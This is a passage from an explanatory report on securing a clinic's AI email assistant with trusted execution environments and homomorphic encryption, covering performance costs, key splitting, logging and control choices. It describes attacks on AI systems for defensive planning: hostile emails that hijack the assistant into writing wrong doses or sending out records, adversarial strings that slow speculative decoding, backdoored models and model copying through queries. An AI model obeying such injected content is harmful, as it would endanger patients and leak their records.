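Ross and Swanson require agencies to protect keys as carefully as the most sensitive data on the system, so the clinic's keys also rate high. The ratings measure harm, not likelihood, so agencies have to combine them with information about threats. But the ratings do show that the clinic needs more than encryption, which mostly protects confidentiality.

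NIST, the US standards agency that published this scheme, also sorts attacks on AI by the attacker's goal. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) uses the categories of availability, integrity and privacy, and adds misuse for generative AI, where a user gets around the system owner's restrictions. It lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy. For example, a hostile email could keep the clinic's assistant busy for hours, make it write a wrong dose, or make it send out records. The report also notes that secure computation during training does not prevent attacks through queries.

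In a presentation of the taxonomy, Vassilev argued that nobody can maximise every desirable property of an AI system at once. For example, making a model harder to fool can make it less accurate. Organisations therefore have to set priorities for each system and use.

### What a TEE costs in speed

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) now slow language models very little. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 models inside Intel's TEEs and on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. On a single Intel processor, the TEE reduced the number of tokens per second by less than 10% and increased the wait for each token by less than 20%. On the H100, tokens per second fell by 4 to 8%. With TDX, one of Intel's TEEs, the loss rose to 12–24% when a model ran across two processors, partly because the hardware encrypts all data moving between them. Intel provided funding and hardware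 for the study.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared runs with and without protection on the same machine, using NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs. With protection on, well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3% of their performance, while standard software without adjustments lost 30 to 40%. Training on eight GPUs lost 10 to 13%, because the GPUs encrypt the large amounts of data they exchange.

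Most of the avoidable loss comes from the way the processor gives the GPU its work. Each instruction to start a calculation took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a test program that sent about 181 of these instructions per step of text generation, each step took 2.6 milliseconds without protection and 6.4 with it. When the researchers recorded all the instructions once and had the GPU replay them as a unit, the protected step took only 4% longer than the unprotected one. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) also attributes the loss to the connection between processor and GPU, and measured matrix multiplication on a protected GPU at 99.8% of its normal speed.

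Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field. They did not measure attestation or the time a confidential virtual machine takes to start, but their results for well-configured systems suggest that speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid TEEs. If the clinic spent $20,000 a year on GPU time, a 3% loss would cost it $600, which is probably less than the cost of setting the system up correctly.

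### What FHE costs in speed

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) is still far slower. The fastest results for Llama 3, an eight-billion-parameter model, cover only the first stage of a reply, in which the model processes the prompt. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports processing 128 encrypted tokens, roughly 100 words, in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), by another team, reports a time of about 366 seconds on one H100.

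Without encryption, the GPU mainly has to read about 16 GB of weights from memory at this stage, which takes an H100 about 5 milliseconds. Even allowing for other work, FHE makes this stage roughly 10,000 times slower. If the clinic's forty morning emails were 100 words each, one H100 would need 63 minutes to process them with FHE before starting the first word of any reply.

However, FHE is improving quickly. In 2025 the leading system took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base, a much smaller language model from 2018, on one A100 GPU. A system by You and colleagues took 24.6 seconds on the same type of GPU. *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.36 minutes per input for BERT-Base when processing many inputs together. Another 24-fold speedup would bring the 94.5 seconds for Llama 3 down to about four, which would be acceptable for emails if the rest of the reply became equally fast.

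### Ways a protected service can stop

Neither technique stops the cloud provider from switching the machines off, and both add parts that can fail. Suppose a confidential service needs a machine, an attestation verifier, a key server and a relay. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all four work at once 99.6% of the time. The expected downtime rises from about 9 hours a year for the machine alone to about 35 hours for the service.

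The real increase would probably be smaller, because a machine usually needs the key server only when it starts. But an outage can force many machines to restart at once, and none can load the model until the key server works again.

Engineers also have to decide what happens when a security check can't finish. Suppose the verifier can't download the latest list of revoked certificates. It can reject every machine, which protects confidentiality but makes the service unavailable, or skip the list, which might let in a machine with a stolen key. A chip maker can cause the same conflict by revoking firmware with a known flaw, because any machine the provider has not yet updated will then fail attestation.

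If the clinic stores records under an FHE key and loses the only copy of the key, nobody can read those records again. Extra copies of the key make this less likely but give a thief more places to steal it from.

A better method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits the key into three pieces so that any two can restore it. Suppose the key is 7 and arithmetic is modulo 101. The clinic picks a random number, 20, and draws the line y = 7 + 20x. The line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 27, 47 and 67, and the clinic gives one of these points to each of three people. Any two of them can work out the line. The first two subtract 27 from 47 to get the slope, 20, and then subtract 20 from 27 to get the key, 7. One person alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point could have any value at x = 0.

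Suppose that every copy or piece has a 2% chance of being lost in a year and a separate 2% chance of being stolen:

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance that thieves get the key |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 2% | 2% |
| Three full copies | 0.0008% | 5.9% |
| Three pieces, any two of which restore the key | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Splitting the key reduces both risks, as long as the three people don't keep their pieces in the same office.

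### Inputs that make a model slow

Attackers can also slow a service down with requests that look normal. A conventional denial-of-service attack floods a server with traffic, so operators limit the number and size of requests. A latency attack can stay within those limits because it makes each request take more work. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a harmless-looking prompt that reportedly made a model write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning.

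Two attacks from 2026 slow down speculative decoding by making the large model reject more of the small model's drafts. If the small model gives its drafted token a probability of q and the large model gives the same token a probability of p, the large model accepts it with probability

min(1, p / q)

If the small model gives "milk" an 80% probability of being the next word and the large model gives it 20%, the large model accepts it a quarter of the time. A rejection also discards every token drafted after it.

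Suppose the small model drafts four tokens, and each has a chance r of being accepted if all the earlier ones were accepted. The expected number of accepted tokens is r + r² + r³ + r⁴, and each time the large model checks a draft, it also produces one token of its own. With r = 0.8, each check produces about 3.4 tokens in total. If an attacker lowers r to 0.4, each check produces about 1.6, so the large model has to run about twice as often for the same text.

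Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding*, searched for a short string that, when added to a prompt, makes the draft and target models disagree. On school mathematics problems, the average time per answer rose from 26.05 to 42.29 seconds, while the share of correct answers fell only from 82.1% to 80.2%. The same string more than doubled the time for programming tasks but made the answers noticeably worse. The attacker needs copies of both models to find the string.

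*Speedbumps* (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis, 2026) tested an attacker who controls only a document that the model reads, as a stranger who emails the clinic would. Depending on the task, the attack reduced the speed gain from drafting by 12.2 to 36.8%. In the worst case, the large model ran 3.2 times as often per token. The attack also made the replies worse, and when the researchers adjusted it to preserve the quality of the replies, most of the slowdown disappeared. The attacker also needs a copy of the large model.

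The clinic would hardly notice if an email reply took 42 seconds instead of 26, but a provider with thousands of customers would need more GPUs to produce the same amount of text.

Gu, Gao and colleagues suggest giving each request a work budget. The budget has to limit the work entering a compute-heavy stage, because limiting only the results may not help. For example, if a provider capped visible replies at 300 words, a model could still write 30,000 tokens of hidden reasoning first. A program inside a TEE can enforce the budget by counting tokens and time, without anyone having to read the request.

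FHE largely avoids these attacks because the server can't vary the amount of work based on text it can't read. For the same reason, it can't use shortcuts such as speculative decoding, so every customer's request requires the full computation.

### What a provider can no longer see

ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI systems in 2025. They require operators to log system and user actions to help investigate incidents, and they recommend checking the logs for unusual behaviour. Apple's rule against keeping users' requests limits what such logs can contain.

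Misuse teams can no longer compare requests over time, and engineers also lose some of their tools. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA disables detailed profiling and precise GPU timers in confidential mode because an attacker could use them to learn about protected data. They had to turn on debug mode to time individual instructions to the GPU, which a provider shouldn't do when processing real patients' emails.

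A clinic without logs also finds it harder to recover from an attack. Suppose it discovers that hostile emails have been reaching its assistant for a week. It might learn from a log that the assistant opened and sent out only 12 patients' records. Without the log, it might have to warn all 10,000 patients.

Software inside the protected boundary can replace some of this information by checking for abuse and reporting only the category of any it finds. It can also keep a count for each account and delete the text, but a count reveals much less about a coordinated attack than the requests would.

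The clinic can also log events on its own computers. It needs to record only which patient's file the assistant opened, which tool it used and where it sent the result, and it can encrypt this log under its own key. The log would help against hostile emails and stolen logins, but not against a malicious customer, who can switch the logging off.

Aggregate statistics can reveal a widespread attack without identifying anyone. Suppose 40,000 clinics want to report whether their assistant tried to contact an unknown address this week. Each clinic's software tosses a coin. On heads it answers truthfully, and on tails it tosses again and answers yes or no at random. A "yes" from a particular clinic therefore does not prove that it had an incident. If a share s of the clinics had one, the expected share of "yes" answers is s/2 + 1/4. If 10,400 clinics (26%) answer "yes", the estimate of s is about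 2%, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9%. The provider would learn that hundreds of clinics probably have a problem, but not which ones. It could not detect an attack on a single clinic this way, because random variation in the answers would hide it.

Companies have made different choices in their deployed services. Apple keeps no general-purpose logs, Anthropic requires some customers to keep their requests for 30 days, and OpenAI plans to receive only brief alerts. Apple, Meta and Google all use TEEs for their large models. Apple also uses homomorphic encryption, but only for small jobs such as looking up an unknown caller's number in a database.

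### The clinic's threats and controls

The table lists the main threats to the clinic and its model supplier, and shows whether a confidential virtual machine or FHE, if set up correctly, would help against each.

| Threat | Goal at risk | Confidential virtual machine | FHE | Other controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator at the cloud provider reads the server's memory | Confidentiality | Yes | Yes | Contracts and staff checks |
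| A technician taps the wires to the memory chips | Confidentiality | No | Yes | Guarded data centres and checks on the host's software |
| An observer learns topics from the size and timing of traffic | Confidentiality | No | Partly | Padded replies sent at fixed times |
| A hostile email takes over the assistant | All three | No | No | Access only to the sender's record, and staff approval of messages |
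| Malware steals a login from the clinic | Confidentiality and integrity | No | No | Device-bound sessions |
| The provider substitutes a cheaper model | Integrity | Yes | No | Proofs of inference |
| The approved model has a backdoor | Integrity | No | No | Testing, and a pharmacist who checks doses |
| The provider or the key server goes down | Availability | No; adds parts that can fail | No | A second provider and a procedure on paper |
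| The clinic loses its key | Availability | Not usually a risk | No; creates the risk | Split backups |
| An input inflates computing time | Availability | No | Mostly | Work budgets |
| A customer copies the model through queries | Confidentiality of the model | No | No | Query limits and less detailed outputs |

The confidential virtual machine stops two of the eleven threats, but it can still be worth buying because one of those two might be the most important.

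### Which control to buy first

Suppose the clinic can afford one more control this year, and each option costs $10,000. The expected saving from a control is

p × L × e

where p is the chance of a successful attack this year without the control, L is the harm it would do in dollars, and e is the share of such attacks that the control stops.

All the figures below are invented. Theft of the clinic's records costs $1,000,000 and a long outage costs $50,000. The last three columns are for different attackers the clinic might expect, and each cell in them gives p, then the expected saving.

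| Control | L | e | Ordinary criminals | Someone who can bribe the provider's staff | An extortionist who wants to stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential virtual machine | $1,000,000 | 90% | 0.1%; $900 | 10%; **$90,000** | 0.1%; $900 |
| Limits on the assistant's tools | $1,000,000 | 90% | 5%; **$45,000** | 3%; $27,000 | 1%; $9,000 |
| Device-bound logins | $1,000,000 | 80% | 4%; $32,000 | 3%; $24,000 | 2%; $16,000 |
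| Backup service | $50,000 | 75% | 20%; $7,500 | 20%; $7,500 | 60%; **$22,500** |

To defend against ordinary criminals, the clinic should first limit what the assistant's tools can do. A confidential virtual machine would cost about eleven times what it saves. It would be as worthwhile as the tool limits only if the chance of an attack through the provider were 5% instead of 0.1%.

If the likely attacker can bribe the provider's staff, as might be true for a clinic that treats politicians, the confidential virtual machine becomes the best purchase by a wide margin. This assumes that the hardware stops 90% of these attacks. It might stop fewer if a bribed technician taps the memory instead of copying it with software. Below 27%, the tool limits would again be the better purchase.

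The best choice also depends on what the clinic has already bought. A clinic worried about ordinary criminals, for example, should buy device-bound logins once it has limited the tools.

Nobody knows these probabilities well, and a clinic that made them up to justify a decision it had already made would learn nothing. It is more useful to work out how wrong a figure would have to be to change the decision, as with the 5% and the 27%.

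The calculation also leaves out wrong doses, because including them would mean putting a price on a patient's life. The federal ratings don't require such a price. Doses rate high for integrity because a wrong one can kill, so the clinic can require a pharmacist to check every dose, whatever the table shows about its other purchases.

### Three organisations with different priorities

A hospital, a consumer chat service and a developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable models available) could all buy the same confidential hardware, but they would have different reasons and should spend the rest of their money differently. These ratings are illustrative:

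| Organisation and its main asset | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital: patient records and treatment | High | High | High |
| Consumer chat service: users' conversations | High | Moderate | Low |
| Frontier developer: model weights | High | High | Moderate |

A hospital should start with failures that could injure patients within hours. Staff must be able to give the right medicine when the AI service is down, and someone must check any dose it suggests. The hospital should then limit what the assistant can open and send, because it receives documents from thousands of outsiders. A TEE is worth adding, particularly since it slows the system so little, but the hospital should first find out what happens when attestation fails. The hospital should also keep a log, under its own control, of the assistant's actions.

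A consumer chat service holds the secrets of millions of people who can't inspect its servers or negotiate a contract. One careless employee could expose a huge number of conversations, while an hour's outage would mostly be an annoyance. TEEs, relays, prompt deletion and padded traffic therefore come first. Some users will be attackers, so the service needs checks inside the boundary and can't rely on ones that run on users' devices. It also has to accept missing some abuse that a full log would have revealed.

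The frontier developer has the strongest reason to buy confidential hardware, because a thief needs to copy the weights only once. Its likely attackers include governments that can bribe a technician or plant one, so it also needs physical protection that NVIDIA's design does not provide. It should also limit queries. To protect the weights, the developer may accept some outages by keeping its key server offline most of the time and having it refuse any machine that fails a check.

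That decision would also affect a hospital that rents this developer's model. If a power cut restarted the provider's machines at night, the hospital's assistant might stay down until the developer's staff brought the key server online. The hospital's contract should state how long that can take, and its staff need a way to work without the assistant until then.
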